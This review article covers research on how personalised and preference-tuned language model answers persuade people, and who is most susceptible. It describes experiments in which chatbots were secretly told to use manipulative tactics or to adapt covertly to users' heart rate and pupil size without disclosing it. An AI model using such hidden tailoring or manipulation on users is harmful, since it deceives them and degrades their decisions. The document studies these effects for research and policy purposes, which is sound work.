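# How personalised and preference-aligned AI responses persuade, and who is most susceptible

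## What do personalisation, preference alignment and persuasion mean here?

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce written replies to what users type. Personalisation means giving the model information about the person asking. Preference tuning means training it further on people's choices between alternative answers, so that it gives more of what people choose. Both practices fit answers to readers, though in different ways, and both have raised the worry that fitted answers shift beliefs and behaviour more than general ones, and shift some people more than others. The research comes from computer science, social psychology and philosophy, which do not always use the same words for the same things.

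### One question, three models

Suppose a user writes that a colleague has presented his analysis to the department as her own, and asks whether to confront her.

A model that has only that message will probably give general advice, such as checking what happened, raising it in private, and going to a manager if the talk fails. Even this answer draws on some information about the user, because an angry or hesitant tone can affect the reply, but the model has no record of him from before the conversation.

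A second model might get the same message and also be told that the user started the job six weeks ago, is on probation and avoids conflict. Its answer may suggest waiting until the probation review, or offer an opening line for someone who finds such talks hard. A profile like this changes the answer without determining what it recommends, because a dislike of conflict can justify either encouraging him to speak up or reassuring him that he may let it go.

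Those facts can reach the model in several ways, which *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) sorts by whether they work on the model's input, the model itself or its training objective. The simplest way is to add a few lines of profile to the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The user or the company can add these lines, and if someone deletes them, the answer becomes general again. With stored memory, the system keeps notes from earlier conversations outside the model, searches them when a new question arrives, and copies the best matches into the prompt. If the user mentioned his probation last month, he may not have to mention it again, but if the search misses the note about it, the note won't affect the answer. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all now have memory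 that lasts from one session to the next.

The remaining way to personalise a model is to change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer can train some of them on one person's writing or choices, so that the prompt doesn't need to include anything about that person. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), this takes a lot of data from each user, the model may overfit to that user's habits, and the computing costs are higher than for prompting or retrieval. Weights are also harder to inspect than stored notes. A user can in principle read and delete a note about probation, but nobody can find that information by reading the weights.

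The third model has no profile and no memory. Its developers showed many people pairs of answers, recorded which they chose, and adjusted the weights accordingly. If those people tended to choose answers that took the asker's side, the model may start its reply by telling our user that he has every right to be angry. The weights carry information here too, but about the people who compared the answers. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) points out that standard preference tuning mostly captures what a population prefers rather than what an individual prefers. An answer can therefore feel personal without being tailored to the user. "Preference-aligned output" covers any answer shaped to what users in general, or one user, tend to prefer.

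In practice, personalisation and preference tuning overlap. Some developers train a model on a single user's preferences, which does both at once, and ordinary commercial chatbots have gone through preference tuning before they receive any user profile. An experiment that compares "personalised" with "generic" answers from such a chatbot therefore measures the effect of adding the profile, but not the effect of the tuning, which both sets of answers share.

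### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion here means a change in someone's belief, attitude or behaviour caused by communication. A belief is something the person accepts as true (she took the credit on purpose). An attitude is an evaluation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) follows social psychology in defining attitude change as a shift in the evaluation's direction or strength (he thinks worse of her than he did). Behaviour is what the person does, such as knocking on her door.

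Many researchers define persuasion as intentional. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the experiments, count only intentional attempts to move people in a specified direction. That definition suits a study in which the researcher tells a model to argue for a carbon tax. It suits the question about the colleague less well, because nobody has given the model a side to argue, yet its answer may decide what the user does. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) similarly criticises earlier work on persuasive strategies for relying on explicit instructions to persuade and overlooking everyday conversations. Defining persuasion by its effect covers both situations. It also includes accurate answers that correct a mistake, so calling something persuasion in this sense doesn't imply that it is good or bad.

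Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats it as one form of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. The paper defines a manipulative output as one that exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) emphasises concealment, defining manipulation as covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities.

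Philosophers have not agreed on what counts as manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, groups the main accounts into those that see manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and finds counterexamples to each. Nagging and guilt trips are hardly hidden, for instance, and peer pressure need not trick anybody. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that the "bypassing reason" account is also too broad, because people often accept what others tell them without conscious reasoning, and ordinary testimony is not manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their own distinction is hard to maintain in practice, since a fitness coach might cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client about his body in the same session.

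Still, the definitions agree on enough to show why tailoring alone does not make influence manipulative. Tailoring determines what content reaches a person, whereas manipulation depends on how that content influences him. If the model uses the profile to point out that dismissal is easier during probation, it supplies a relevant fact that the user would presumably welcome even if he knew why it was included. If it uses the same profile to tell him falsely that the whole office already thinks he is weak, it exploits a known fear. Susser and colleagues give a similar pair of cases. A doctor's contact details on a health website are unlikely to influence anyone covertly, but a psychiatrist's advertisement timed to reach people suspected of depression at their lowest hours is manipulative on their account. The European Commission takes much the same position in its 2025 guidelines on the practices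 that the EU's AI Act prohibits. It says that advertising that uses AI to personalise content is "not inherently manipulative", but that secretly inferring shoppers' emotions to offer them higher prices at a weak moment is manipulative. Manipulation also does not require tailoring, since a false deadline can pressure people the manipulator knows nothing about.

This view of tailoring is arguably too lenient. Information about a person also reveals their weaknesses, and a selection of true facts can mislead. Someone who doesn't realise that an answer draws on something they confided last month can't take that into account when judging the answer. If concealment is what makes influence manipulative, some memory-based answers are close to manipulative even though every sentence in them is true.

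### How a persuasion experiment works

To find out whether a message changed someone's mind, a researcher needs to know what that person would have thought without it. Nobody can observe this directly, so experiments estimate it from other people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), follows the usual design. The researchers recruited 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India and gave them a question about public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Each participant first marked a position on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned about a third of them to read a set of information cards and the rest to chat for at least five turns with a language model. They had secretly instructed the model to argue for one side and, for half of these participants, to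 use manipulative tactics as well. Everyone then marked the scale again and decided whether to act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in temperament, loneliness and age, so a later difference between them is probably due to the treatment. The control group shows how much people change without the treatment, and the first measurement shows where each person began. On public policy, both versions of the chatbot strengthened beliefs more often than the cards did, but on health, the version without manipulative instructions did so less often than the cards.

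The meaning of a result depends on the control. The cards in this study also favoured one side, so a chatbot that was only as persuasive as the cards may still have changed people's opinions. The control matters even more for personalisation, because comparing a tailored message with no message doesn't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of receiving a message. To isolate the effect of tailoring, researchers must compare the tailored message with a general one of otherwise equal quality. Timing also limits what the results show, because nearly all the experiments that Noels and colleagues reviewed measured opinions straight after the exchange, and few followed up with participants weeks later.

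### How large is an effect?

Researchers report results in several units that are easy to confuse. In an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues that the survey describes, 24.4% of people who had read nothing agreed with a propaganda claim, compared with 43.5% of those who had read an article on it by GPT-3, an early language model. The difference is 19.1 percentage points, or about nineteen more people in every hundred, which is a relative increase of 78%. Researchers also use percentage points for the average movement on a 0–100 scale, where a five-point shift could come from everyone moving slightly or a few people moving a long way.

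An odds ratio compares the odds in two groups, where the odds are the number of people who agree divided by the number who do not. In the same experiment, the odds were 0.32 (24.4 / 75.6) without the article and 0.77 (43.5 / 56.5) with it, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.4. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The article made people 1.8 times as likely to agree, not 2.4 times. An odds ratio also does not indicate how common the outcome is. If only 1% of the control group had agreed, the same ratio would have meant a rise to about 2.4%, or 1.4 percentage points.

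Odds ratios also need a yes-or-no outcome, which can discard information. Akbulut and colleagues count a belief as flipped when it crosses the middle of the scale to the side that the model or the cards favoured. A participant who goes from 49 to 51 therefore counts as flipped, while one who moves much further, from 10 to 45, does not.

Cohen's d expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. If the treated group averages 55 on a 0–100 scale, the control group averages 50, and the standard deviation is 25, then d is 5 divided by 25, or 0.2, which is small by convention. If scores also follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen treated person would score higher than a randomly chosen control about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. With a standard deviation of 10, the same five-point difference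 would give a d of 0.5, which is conventionally medium. Researchers can use d to compare studies with different scales, but d can be large simply because the people in a group already thought alike.

### Liking an answer, finding it convincing, changing one's mind

Our user might enjoy the tailored answer and find it convincing, yet still do exactly what he had planned to do before he asked. Enjoying an answer, finding it convincing and acting on it are separate outcomes, and studies often measure only one of them. *I understand your perspective* (2026) observes that much of the literature concerns how persuasive people perceive a message to be. Such ratings are easy to collect, but a reader can admire an argument without changing his opinion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that these ratings may overstate real persuasion, partly because participants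 give the answer they think is expected and partly because the situation is hypothetical. For each study it pooled, it therefore used whichever measure was closest to an actual change in belief or behaviour.

How much people like an AI also doesn't always predict how they behave. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites recent experiments in which a chatbot asked for charitable donations. Varying its emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it and how empathetic they found it, but did not consistently change what they decided to give. The survey also reports that when Böhm and colleagues told participants that a piece of advice came from an AI, they thought the source less competent but were just as willing to follow the advice. A finding that users prefer personalised answers is therefore weak evidence about whether those answers change minds.

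### Susceptibility and exposure

A person is more susceptible than others if the same exposure changes his beliefs or behaviour more than it changes theirs. Exposure is how much, how long and in what way he uses a model. Someone who asks about the colleague every night for a month may change his views more than someone who asks once, even though each answer influences him no more. If lonely people hold more chatbot-influenced beliefs, the cause could be greater susceptibility, longer use, or both, and a survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

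Researchers can hold exposure roughly constant in an experiment, but they also have to subtract the change that would have happened anyway. For example, if anxious participants move ten points after a chat and seven after reading neutral cards, the chatbot itself added three points. If calm participants move six points after the chat and one after the cards, it added five. The calm group was therefore more susceptible to the chatbot, even though the anxious group moved further after the chat. A trait or circumstance that makes an effect larger or smaller, as anxiety does here, is usually called a moderator.

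Akbulut and colleagues show how hard this is to establish. All their chat participants had at least five turns, yet outcomes still differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the United Kingdom or the United States. That could be a difference in susceptibility. But the tests pooled the experimental conditions and compared how often each outcome occurred in each country, not how much more effective the chatbot was than the cards there. Participants in different countries also considered different policies.

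Susceptibility in this sense is also distinct from vulnerability in law. The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities protects people on grounds of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Under the Commission's guidelines, loneliness, which anyone may experience, does not count as such a situation, though the Act's separate ban on manipulative techniques may cover its exploitation. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities can therefore protect groups that no experiment has found easier to persuade, and it may not cover some people who are easier to persuade than most.

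## Why would a tailored message feel more relevant, and why might that persuade?

Psychologists have proposed several processes by which tailoring a message might help change a reader's mind, most of them long before language models existed. In each, certain wording causes a reaction, such as feeling addressed, understood or spied on, and that reaction makes the reader more or less likely to revise a belief. A reader can have the reaction without revising the belief.

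### Personal relevance and careful reading

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model to explain why some attitude changes last and others fade. Elaboration is effort spent on the content of a message, such as weighing its reasons or thinking of objections. People who make this effort take the "central route", and the quality of the arguments decides whether they agree. People who lack the motivation or ability to make it take the "peripheral route" and rely on simpler cues, such as how attractive the speaker is. The model predicts that attitude changes are larger and last longer when people take the central route.

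Personal relevance motivates people to read closely. When a response mentions the user's probation, he can see that the advice concerns him, so he reads it more carefully. He is then more likely to accept good reasons than if he had skimmed, but he is also more likely to notice bad ones. On this account, the effect of relevance depends on the quality of the argument, and tailoring a weak argument could make it less persuasive.

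Chaiken (1980) led some participants to expect that they would later discuss the topic of a persuasive message, and others to expect a different topic. Those who expected to discuss the message's topic changed their opinions more when it contained six arguments than when it contained fewer, and the communicator's likability made no difference to them. The others responded to likability but not to the number of arguments. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) varied the strength of the arguments and their source. In their data, plotted in Macmillan's *Effect of persuasive arguments on attitude under various experimental conditions*, argument strength had more effect than the source when the issue was highly relevant to people, and less when it was not.

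These experiments varied how much an issue mattered to people, whereas tailoring varies how well the wording fits them. Someone who asks a chatbot about his own colleague already cares about the answer, so tailoring it to his profile may add little relevance. An issue can also matter to people in different ways. In a meta-analytic review, Johnson and Eagly argue that researchers had used "involvement" for three different things: a person may care about a topic because it touches his values, because it affects his future, or because he will have to defend his view in front of others. These may not all affect how he reads in the same way.

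It is easier to test whether a language model can make a text feel more relevant. In *When a Story Feels Like Mine*, Quan, Olalere and colleagues (2026) asked 31 people aged 61 to 82 about a health habit they wanted to start or keep up, what got in the way and why it mattered to them. GPT-4o-mini used the answers to infer what kind of support each person needed, pick a small strategy, and write a first-person story of 300 to 375 words about somebody with a similar difficulty. For a reader who kept abandoning a walking habit, the strategy might be a "two-day rule". Participants read two stories written for them and two that everyone received, and rated each on seven-point scales.

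The tailored stories scored 0.58 points higher for relevance and 0.40 points higher for relatability, though the relatability result held up less well in further checks. Ratings of empathy with the narrator did not differ reliably, but when participants had to choose the story they empathised with most, 22 of the 31 chose a tailored one, compared with about half expected by chance. That test was not adjusted for the four other choices participants made. More than half of the ratings were at the top of the scale, which left little room for tailoring to raise them.

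The comparison also favoured the tailored stories because both fixed stories were about eating, while the tailored ones could be about whatever the participant was struggling with. Someone who wanted to walk more would presumably have found even an untailored story about walking more relevant than one about eating. Choosing the right topic may therefore explain much of the gain, and the study can't show how much the finer details added. It also didn't measure whether anyone changed a belief or took up a habit, although one participant said that the two-day rule "might help me".

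### A match with values or motives

A message can also fit what the reader wants or believes in. The model makes the same recommendation but presents it as serving something he already values. He then sees agreeing as consistent with the kind of person he is, so he accepts the recommendation more readily. A model might tell our user to confront his colleague because honesty matters, or because he could lose his job if he stays silent, depending on whether his profile suggests he cares more about honesty or job security.

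Teeny, Siev and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion* that most research on such matching has concluded that it helps, but they also analyse cases in which it backfired. The usual experiment compares matched messages with mismatched ones, which can exaggerate the benefit of matching. Suppose an appeal to loyalty moves people who prize loyalty by six points and everyone else by two. The four-point gap looks like the benefit of a match. But if an appeal to no particular value would have moved both groups by five, then matching gained one point and mismatching lost three. *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* argues that studies commonly confound these two effects, and reports two experiments with American adults in which mismatched messages could actively reduce persuasion. This matters for a chatbot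 with memory because its profile of a user can be wrong or out of date, in which case a general answer would have been safer.

Matching also assumes that different people are persuaded by different reasons. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) notes that earlier work has disputed this assumption, even though most scholars accept that targeted messages can persuade. If nearly everyone finds the same argument the most convincing, using a profile can't improve on sending that argument to everybody. The next section covers trials of messages written for people's recorded traits, which bear directly on this assumption.

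### Similarity, understanding and tone

Other proposed explanations involve the reader's feelings about the speaker. One is shared identity, where a sign that the speaker belongs to the reader's group or has faced the same trouble produces liking and trust, and people tend to agree more readily with those they like. El-Sayed and colleagues draw this link from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's work on human persuasion. They only hypothesise that a model could build trust faster by pretending to share a user's interests, and they leave open how far people can see an AI as sharing their interests at all. The story study does not settle this, because Quan and colleagues presented the stories as posts by older adults in online communities, so readers who recognised themselves in a narrator thought the narrator was a person.

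Feeling understood may work differently. People may become less defensive and more willing to consider the other side if a reply accurately restates their concern before disagreeing. Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 people talk with chatbots that opposed their most polarised political views in different communication styles. Talking to the chatbots made views on the issue less polarised. Chatbots that used active listening and acknowledged the participant's view also produced warmer feelings towards political opponents, more intellectual humility and more willingness to talk to people who disagree. These effects of style concern openness and goodwill, which a person can gain without adopting the chatbot's position.

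Understanding someone usually requires asking questions, and humans may do this better than models. The University of British Columbia's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which human persuaders were better than GPT-4 at asking questions to learn about the participant. But GPT-4 wrote four times as many sentences, made more arguments and gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands. It also agreed more often and used more pleasantries, and people found its conversations more pleasant. A chatbot can apparently make a conversation pleasant through general good manners, without knowing much about the other person.

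A model can also build rapport by mirroring the user's vocabulary or mood. This makes the exchange feel easier, and the resulting trust makes agreement more likely. El-Sayed and colleagues cite evidence that people enjoy interactions more when an AI system mimics them, and an experiment in which adapting to users' sentiment made dialogues shorter and more persuasive. They also point out that guilt tends to make people more likely to agree, while anger sometimes makes them argue back more. Matching an angry user's tone could therefore please the user but make them harder to persuade. Changing the tone may also have no measurable effect. In the story study, independent raters confirmed that the humorous versions were funnier, but humour did not significantly affect older readers' ratings of relevance, relatability or empathy.

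### Adapting to a heartbeat

*Sensed but Not Told*, a November 2026 study, tested adaptation that participants could not see. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil size. Each held four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they had chosen. In half of the conversations, the model received the readings after every turn, with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. The experimenter told participants about the sensing only after the second conversation.

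Before that disclosure, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 on a seven-point scale with sensing on and 2.33 with it off. The difference in attitude change was smaller. Across all conversations, before and after disclosure, participants shifted 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position with sensing on (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). They moved at least one point towards it in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. One participant thought the chatbot's points were "quite valid" but said it hadn't changed their mind because their opinion was already very strong.

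The design can't show that the chatbot read people's emotions and exploited them, because switching sensing off removed both the signals and the instruction to adapt, and either could have contributed. In a preliminary test, judges saw emotion-based adaptation in almost every reply when the model had both, but in only 15% of judgements when it had the instruction alone. This shows that the replies looked different, but not that the model had judged anyone's feelings correctly. Giving the model a stranger's heart rate would have been a useful comparison. The style of the conversations also changed. With sensing on, 68% of replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with it off, and a chatbot could make more statements and ask fewer questions without knowing anything about its listener.

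### When tailoring provokes resistance

Tailoring can also work against persuasion by provoking reactance, a mixture of anger, or other negative emotion, and counterarguing that arises when people think someone is threatening their freedom to decide. If an answer opens with "Since you're on probation and hate conflict", the user may wonder how the system got this information and what the answer is meant to make him do. He then looks for reasons to reject the advice and may end up more attached to his original view.

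This chain depends on the reader noticing the tailoring, and often readers don't. Only eight of the 29 older adults who discussed their stories explicitly identified the personalisation. One said it was "like someone was looking at my brain at my problems", which could express delight or unease, though this person also judged the story relevant. Even people who know a system is adapting may be unable to say how. A participant in the physiological study who had learned about the sensing "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

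Ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness in that study fell by an estimated 1.57 points at the moment of disclosure, and the advantage of sensing shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. Both changes would be expected if people discount a speaker once they recognise the tactic. But every participant learned about the sensing at the same point in the session, so the drop could have other causes. Attitudes also moved towards the chatbot about as much after the disclosure as before, so knowing about the tactic may have lowered people's opinion of the chatbot without protecting them from its influence. The researchers did not measure reactance, so the idea that an AI system provokes it by revealing how much it knows remains a plausible guess.

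### Arguing back less

What people believe about their conversation partner can affect persuasion even without tailoring. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model instructed to argue for the opposite of their initial view. Some participants believed they were talking to an AI, and others believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought their partner was an AI disagreed less, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own position, and were more persuaded.

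The proposed explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind, so they argue less with an AI they think they can't persuade. It holds that arguing makes people produce reasons for what they already think, which strengthens their view, so those who don't argue are easier to persuade. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people, often because they thought it had no real opinions or only hard-coded ones. In support, Tomaino reports that the AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that it could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when participants read a one-way message that they couldn't answer.

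None of this requires a profile, because both conditions used the same kind of model with the same goal and differed only in the label. When an experiment compares a personalised chatbot with a human persuader, some of the effect attributed to the profile may therefore come from the listener's reluctance to argue. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research with a related explanation, in which people are more open to an opposing view from AI because they consider it better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

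Other experiments have not found the same advantage. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (955 participants), a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories and other unwarranted beliefs worked about equally well whether the researchers called it an AI or a human expert. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) expected the AI label to help, but found the reverse in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. After a debate about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory, confidence in it fell by about 7 points out of 100 among people who thought they had debated an AI, and by about 13 among those who thought they had debated a human. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they counterargued, but participants found the supposed AI less neutral and more threatening to their freedom than the supposed human.

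Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. This may have left a more trusting group among those whose partner was labelled human, though the people excluded were similar in age, education and prior belief. The topics may matter more. Someone who mildly prefers morning exercise has little reason to mistrust a chatbot that praises evenings, but a person who suspects a cover-up about a disease may well suspect the chatbot too. Until researchers test both kinds of topic in one experiment, reduced arguing is best seen as something that happens in some conversations with AI, not in general.

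### From feeling relevant to changing belief

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) examined whether tailoring and elaboration increase persuasion. In experiments with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, GPT-4 argued against participants' views on immigration or on teaching in schools. Some participants read a single message, either general or written for their demographic and political profile. Others had a six-turn conversation with the model, either an argument or a "motivational interview" in which it drew out their own reasons for changing their minds instead of supplying any. The researchers predicted that the general message would persuade least and the interview most.

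Attitudes generally moved by 2.5 to 4 percentage points relative to the control groups, but neither the tailored message nor the conversations clearly beat the general message, and the interview was often the weakest. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about two points, so any benefit from tailoring was probably smaller than that. Argyle and colleagues caution that other personal details, longer conversations or stronger motivation might change the result. Six turns with a survey chatbot may not have made people think much harder than reading did, in which case the experiments provide little evidence about elaboration.

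The amount of information in a message may matter more than how well it is tailored to the reader. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, analysed 18,978 conversations and found AI systems more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. They attribute the advantage largely to how fast the systems supply information. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. The technology news site The Decoder reported that in earlier experiments by some of the same researchers, the most persuasive of eight strategies was to give people many facts and pieces of evidence. This worked better than storytelling, moral reframing (recasting a position in terms of the listener's moral values) and deep canvassing, in which the model asks about the listener's views before making its case.

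These results fit one part of the elaboration likelihood model quite well, because Chaiken's involved participants also changed their opinions more when they got more arguments. They give less support to the idea that a profile gets people involved. Experiments have shown that readers find a story more relevant when it describes their own difficulty, and that people who care about an issue respond more to the arguments. But researchers still have to assume that the relevance a profile adds makes people read more carefully than they otherwise would. For shared identity and the feeling of being understood, they have to assume a later step, that liking or trusting a speaker leads people to accept what it says.

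## Do messages written for a person's traits persuade better than general ones?

Researchers can test tailored messages without knowing which of these processes is at work. But comparing matched messages with mismatched ones can exaggerate the benefit of tailoring. Suppose that average support for a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 60 among people who read a matched message, 55 among those who read a good general one, and 48 among those who read a mismatched one. The difference is 12 points between the matched and mismatched messages, but only 5 between the matched and general ones.

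### Phone adverts and political arguments

In 2024, two teams published tests of tailored messages written by language models and reached different conclusions. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,788 people in total. Most used the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For the first experiment, the researchers asked GPT-3 for an iPhone advert aimed at someone "extraverted and enthusiastic", another for someone "reserved and quiet", and similar pairs for other traits. The 120 participants saw each pair together, rated which advert worked better on an 11-point scale, and then filled in a personality questionnaire. The more extraverted, open or conscientious they were, the more they favoured the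 advert written for people like them. Agreeableness made no significant difference.

Later experiments added adverts for sneakers, appeals to exercise, and climate speeches based on moral values such as loyalty or fairness. Of the 33 effects tested across the project, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. According to the abstract, personalised messages had more influence than "non-personalized messages", but in six of the seven experiments the comparison messages were personalised for a different kind of reader.

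Only the last experiment included a general advert. The researchers went back to 297 people whose personalities they had measured months earlier, and had ChatGPT write each person an advert for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers. Each advert addressed the trait on which that person was furthest from average, so someone low in conscientiousness might read "who cares about schedules and plans?" When the researchers counted only the first Rome advert each person saw, the tailored version scored 0.43 points higher for effectiveness than the general one on a seven-point scale, and people said they would pay $117 more for the trip, on a slider that ran to $2,000. When they compared each person's answers to the tailored and general Rome adverts, the gains were smaller, at 0.24 points and $58. For the sneakers, there was no significant gain in either comparison.

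Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) studied microtargeting, which means choosing or writing a message to fit a recipient's recorded traits, in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They asked 8,587 people in the United States for ten facts about themselves, including age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote most of them an argument of about 200 words for one side of a political issue, using between one and nine of those facts without openly mentioning them. Others got an argument tailored to false facts, a general argument, or nothing. Everyone then answered five questions about the issue. The table shows how many percentage points each message added to support, compared with reading nothing.

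| Issue | Matched | General | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| All four, weighted by precision | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

The general argument did best overall, though its lead over the matched one could be chance. Based on a calculation from the reported significance test, the true effect of tailoring was probably between a loss of about 3.6 points and a gain of about 0.9. On China and NATO, the general argument clearly beat the matched one. Almost everyone already supported the position on renewable energy, which may be why no argument had much effect there. Arguments based on nine facts did no better than those based on one. The effect of tailored arguments did not differ significantly by gender, education or party, but it was larger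 among people aged 46 or over.

### Rating a message and agreeing with it

Part of the disagreement comes from what the two teams measured. Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how effective an advert was, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts compared people's views after reading. Different measures gave different results in one experiment by Matz and colleagues, in which each of the 320 participants saw one iPhone advert and one climate speech. People whose traits matched the message rated it as more effective, but they were not willing to pay significantly more for the phone or give significantly more to the politician.

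Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, also relied on ratings. They used a language model to estimate how strongly each of ten political Facebook adverts would appeal to people high in openness, then asked 440 people, and later another 804, how persuasive they found the adverts. Each standard deviation of mismatch between reader and advert lowered the rating by 0.07 or 0.08 points on a five-point scale. When ChatGPT rewrote adverts for people high or low in openness, the drop was 0.03 points. With the older GPT-3, the drop was 0.01 points and not quite statistically significant.

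Effects this small could still matter in a close election. Simchon and colleagues calculate that removing the typical mismatch would persuade another 2,490 people out of every 100,000. But they count someone as persuaded when that person rates an advert above the middle of the scale, which people can do without changing their opinion or vote.

Simchon and colleagues defend such ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a moderate correlation (0.41) between how persuasive people say a message is and their attitudes or intentions. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about what this correlation shows. Critics point out that a correlation across people doesn't show which message works better. Keen environmentalists may rate every climate advert highly and also hold strong views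 about the climate, which would produce a correlation even if the best-rated advert changed no more minds than the rest. In support of the ratings, Carrella and colleagues cite a trial in which people who saw vaping-prevention adverts with higher ratings were later less susceptible to vaping.

In their own three experiments, with between 432 and 669 people each, participants again rated political adverts that matched their openness as more persuasive than ones that didn't. This held even when a pop-up warned that an advert "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you". The experiments were large enough to detect a 5% fall in ratings, so the warning probably had little effect. In the heart-rate study described earlier, by contrast, ratings of the chatbot fell sharply after participants learned that it had been receiving their pulse, which may be more unsettling than a pop-up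 about writing style.

### Which comparison, and which traits

If Hackenburg and Margetts had left out the general argument, as most of the personality experiments did, they would have reported that matched arguments beat mismatched ones by 1.7 points overall, and by 4.7 points on NATO, where the difference was statistically significant. With the general argument included, tailoring appears to be a slight disadvantage. But the choice of comparison can't fully explain why their results differ from those of the personality experiments, because the overall 1.7-point difference was not statistically significant either.

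The general messages also differed in quality. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to act as an expert in political persuasion and choose its arguments, tone and style to persuade as strongly as possible. Matz and colleagues asked ChatGPT only to "Write a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome", and one of the results ended in a string of hashtags. Their tailored prompts at least specified a reader. Some of the tailored adverts' advantage in the Rome experiment may therefore come from being compared with an ordinary general advert, and asking for the most persuasive general advert possible might have narrowed the gap.

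In a published letter, Teeny and Matz also objected that GPT-4 had not personalised the political arguments enough, and that "simple sociodemographics" are a poor substitute for psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accepted the first point. Participants who read a matched argument were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of the general one to say that it would appeal most to someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. Hackenburg and Margetts rejected the second point because age, race and party are strongly related to political attitudes and are the facts that campaigns hold. They also denied concluding that personalisation can't work, and expected that other models or methods might show a benefit.

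Demographic facts may be hard for a model to use well. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what groups think, or may write for the most common opinion in a group and make everyone else in it feel stereotyped. Personality labels carry a similar risk. For some of the sneaker adverts, ChatGPT's instructions described the reader as "disorganized and careless", a description few people would relate to what they want from a shoe.

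### Donation appeals with true and false profiles

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested matched, general and mismatched messages with real money. In the first of two experiments, 658 Americans each saw six short posts on one page, each asking for donations to a different cancer charity. GPT-4.5 wrote three of them, and people trained in the behavioural sciences wrote the other three. Each set of three contained one post written for the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, one general post, and one "falsely personalised" post written for a very different reader. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see an appeal written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. Participants could keep a bonus of ten cents or divide it among the charities.

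In one study, posts personalised to a person's correct profile did not raise significantly more than general posts, but posts personalised to a false profile reduced donations. Among people who donated, correctly personalised posts received 3.8 percentage points more of the donated money than falsely personalised ones (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.3).

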